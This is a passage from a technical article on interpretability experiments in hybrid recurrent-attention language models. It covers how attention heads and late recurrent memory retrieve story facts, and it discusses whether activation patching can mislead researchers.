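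In Nemotron-H, injecting eight of layer 40's 32 heads reproduced practically all of the key effect, and clamping all 32 removed it. The eight heads were chosen on separate examples and beat every random set of eight. In Granite-4.0-H-Micro, eight heads reproduced 69% to 75% of the effect, so the lookup is more spread out in that model. In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, they reproduced 93% to 96%, but 36% to 39% of the effect remained after clamping all the heads in the layer.

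Together with the full transplant and the unmodified run, these tests give the four outputs needed to calculate an interaction. Patching one site at a time can miss that interaction. The published scores compare the gain at the place predicted from the name with the average gain at two others. The unmodified run scores zero by definition.

| Model | Full transplant | All heads injected | All heads clamped | Interaction |
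|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 1.14 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.43 | −0.25 |

In Nemotron-H, the effects of the two routes are nearly additive. In Nemotron-3-Nano, the negative interaction suggests some redundancy, which is plausible because another attention layer further up can also do the lookup.

A further control held the heads' outputs at their values from the donor story, which removed most of the key effect. The heads were therefore looking up the name among the recipient's facts, not just passing on a result from the donor.

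In Nemotron-3-Nano, recurrence also supplies information to a second attention layer. The model's key effect drops across attention layer 33, recovers mainly at recurrent layer 37, and drops again across attention layer 42. To expose layer 37's contribution, Kale and colleagues first weakened the name before layer 33. Replacing layer 37's output then removed 64% of the remaining lookup, while replacing a nearby recurrent layer's output removed none. Restoring layer 37's original output recovered 57% of the loss. Layer 42's heads also became more important once the early name was weaker. Clamping them lowered the right answer by 0.51 logits, compared with 0.38 without the weakening.

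### A lookup after the last attention layer

The evidence so far fits the idea that recurrence prepares the lookup and attention performs it. But many sequential hybrids have a few recurrent layers after the last attention layer. If those layers can still look up where Alice is, they have to do it from their own memory.

The memory swap described earlier tests this. Kale and colleagues took the replacement memories from two extra stories. In both, the question is about Carol's cup, which is in the hall, but one story puts Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other reverses these locations. In the main run, the question is about Alice's ball, and Alice is in the garden. At the final token of that run, the researchers replaced the memory of all the late recurrent layers with the memory from each extra story in turn and compared the results. The swap should favor "kitchen" if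 the layers look up Alice, and "hall" if they only repeat the extra story's answer.

The exchange favored "kitchen" in four of the seven hybrids the researchers tested. The first two columns below give the average factor by which the exchange multiplied the odds. The last column shows how many more stories had "kitchen" as the model's top prediction after the exchange when they also left out the last attention layer's update at the final token.

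| Model | Kitchen against garden | Kitchen against hall | More stories with "kitchen" first, attention update skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 2.7 | 2.0 | 22 points |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 1.7 | 1.5 | 11 points |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.4 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 points |

Two controls support reading this as a lookup of Alice. In Nemotron-H, swapping two places irrelevant to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. When the extra story listed its facts in a different order, so that Alice's new place and her old row pointed to different answers, the model favored her new place over the place in her old row by a factor of 1.9.

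With the attention update in place, attention's large lead for "garden" usually hides this effect, so the first route masks the second. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would see almost no effect.

The late layers seem to read their recurrent memory all the time, not only when attention fails. In another run on Nemotron-H, the exchange raised "kitchen" relative to "hall" by 0.74 logits with the attention update and 0.68 without it. In the other three models, the effect was slightly larger without the update. Skipping attention evidently did little more than remove the lead that had hidden the recurrent lookup.

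The memory is a weak second route, though. The exchange moves its support from "garden" to "kitchen", a shift of 0.98 logits in Nemotron-H. If that support is about equally strong in both cases, it gives "garden" a lead of only about half a logit in an ordinary run. Kale and colleagues also replaced the final-token outputs of Nemotron-H's five late recurrent layers with their averages, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 2.5 points, from 69.8% to 67.3%. The same replacement in five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6 points.

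### Does retrieval belong to attention alone?

Michalak and Abreu removed attention and concluded that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on it. The memory swap contradicts this general claim, but the two studies' data conflict less than their conclusions. RecurrentGemma-9B, the only model in both studies, showed no effect from the memory swap, as expected for a recurrent state without addresses. Jamba, another of the three hybrids that Michalak and Abreu tested, has four recurrent layers after its last attention layer, so the same swap there would test the claim directly.

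Removing attention is also a poor test for a late recurrent lookup. The late layers can only look up Alice if the final token already contains her name, and attention probably helps to put it there. Zeroing attention everywhere could therefore eliminate retrieval even if the late layers had "garden" in their memory and could normally read it. The swap leaves the name in place and changes only what the late layers find when they look it up.

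Afendulev and colleagues make the related claim that the recurrent state doesn't work as an addressable memory for retrieval. This agrees with most of the evidence about which memory determines the answer, including Kale and colleagues' finding that the late lookup rarely changes the first choice. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. In Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H-Small, the answer followed the name rather than the row, so those states are addressable, even if the resulting lookup is usually too weak to determine the answer.

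### When a patch opens a dormant route

All of this depends on patches revealing what the network normally does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can instead produce the expected answer through a normally inactive pathway.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$. The output is

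$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

so only $h_3$ does anything. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Now take the hidden values for an input of 1 and patch in the donor's value for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ has to rise from 1 to 5, so each of them rises by 2. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the patch had changed $h_3$. The difference between the two inputs came from $h_1$, which the output ignores, and the patch used it to switch on $h_2$.

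Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a single direction in one feed-forward layer to control which of two names the model treats as the repeated one. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same test, reducing the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

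In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that such directions reflect how a network represents information, and that natural activations usually vary in ways that later layers partly ignore. They apply the test to $h_3$, the value that does the copying, and find that dropping the ignored part leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

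However, that 20% depends on how the patch is scaled. Dropping part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened direction. With its full length restored, the patch gives 5 for both $h_3$ and the misleading direction. A network with a single output depends on only one direction, and the test always ends up at that direction, so the small example can't show whether the test is reliable.

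Their criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The patch changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the prediction alone. Both points are reasonable, but when part of a layer has a much larger effect than the whole layer, the part's effect is weak evidence about what the layer normally does.

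This problem mostly does not affect Kale and colleagues' experiments, because they transplanted entire streams and memories and did not train any directions. They combined part of one vector with the rest of another only in their swaps, which put one layer's output from one run into a stream from another.

### States assembled from two runs

A more general objection does apply to them. Combining natural values can give an unnatural result, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both normal, but taking the first number from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its center. They tested three common kinds of intervention and found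 such departures in all of them.

Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the difference and what the experimenter wants to claim. Grant and colleagues built a small classifier in which adding the average difference between two classes switched the decision as intended. In one of the two cases they tried, the entire switch came from a hidden unit that stays at zero for every real member of the target class. They also showed that a patch can look harmless in one context and change the output in another, which no finite set of tests can rule out. Because these harmful cases were constructed, they don't show how often the problem affects published results. To approach that question, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives real models extra routes that are inactive on the test prompts, so that researchers can check whether a detection method finds the misleading interventions.

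The memory swap creates an unusual state, since the final token's stream comes from one story and the late memory from another. Both sides of the comparison share this mismatch, so it can't by itself explain why the answer moved toward "kitchen". The mismatch could still have made the late layers rely on their memory more than usual, but one result counts against that. Kale and colleagues made the mismatch worse by giving Nemotron-H's late layers a stream from a different prompt altogether, and the effect on "kitchen" against "hall" fell from 0.68 to 0.37 logits. The effect also fell in the other three models.

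They also checked the network's final states after the memory swaps and found them no more unusual than those of unmodified runs. This is reassuring, but an ordinary-looking output can still come from an unusual computation, as with the hidden unit in Grant and colleagues' classifier.

### Artificial stories and unexplained differences

The stories are lists of 17 generated facts, and the models had to complete them as plain text. Kale and colleagues analyzed only models that answered at least 60% of the questions, which excluded three other hybrids. Ordinary documents repeat facts, paraphrase them and surround them with other clues, so the balance between attention and late recurrence could differ in them.

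Even small changes to the artificial task can alter the result. Nemotron-H's late lookup disappeared when room numbers replaced the places, although the model answered those questions more reliably. The researchers suspected that this was because the numbers took up several tokens, but the effect was still almost absent with single-token numbers and very small with numbers written as words. In Granite-4.0-H-Small, the exchange multiplied the odds by 1.7 for places and only 1.07 for room numbers. Nobody has explained why the effect is so much larger for places.

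Differences between related models are just as puzzling. Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 have the same kind of recurrent layer as the models with a late lookup, and both answer the questions well, but the memory swap had no effect on either. Nvidia made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by removing parts of the 12-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original, yet only the smaller model has the late lookup. The cause could be the pruning, the extra training or the larger number of recurrent layers after its last attention layer (eight instead of four). Repeating the memory swap on checkpoints saved during the pruning and retraining would show when the lookup appeared.
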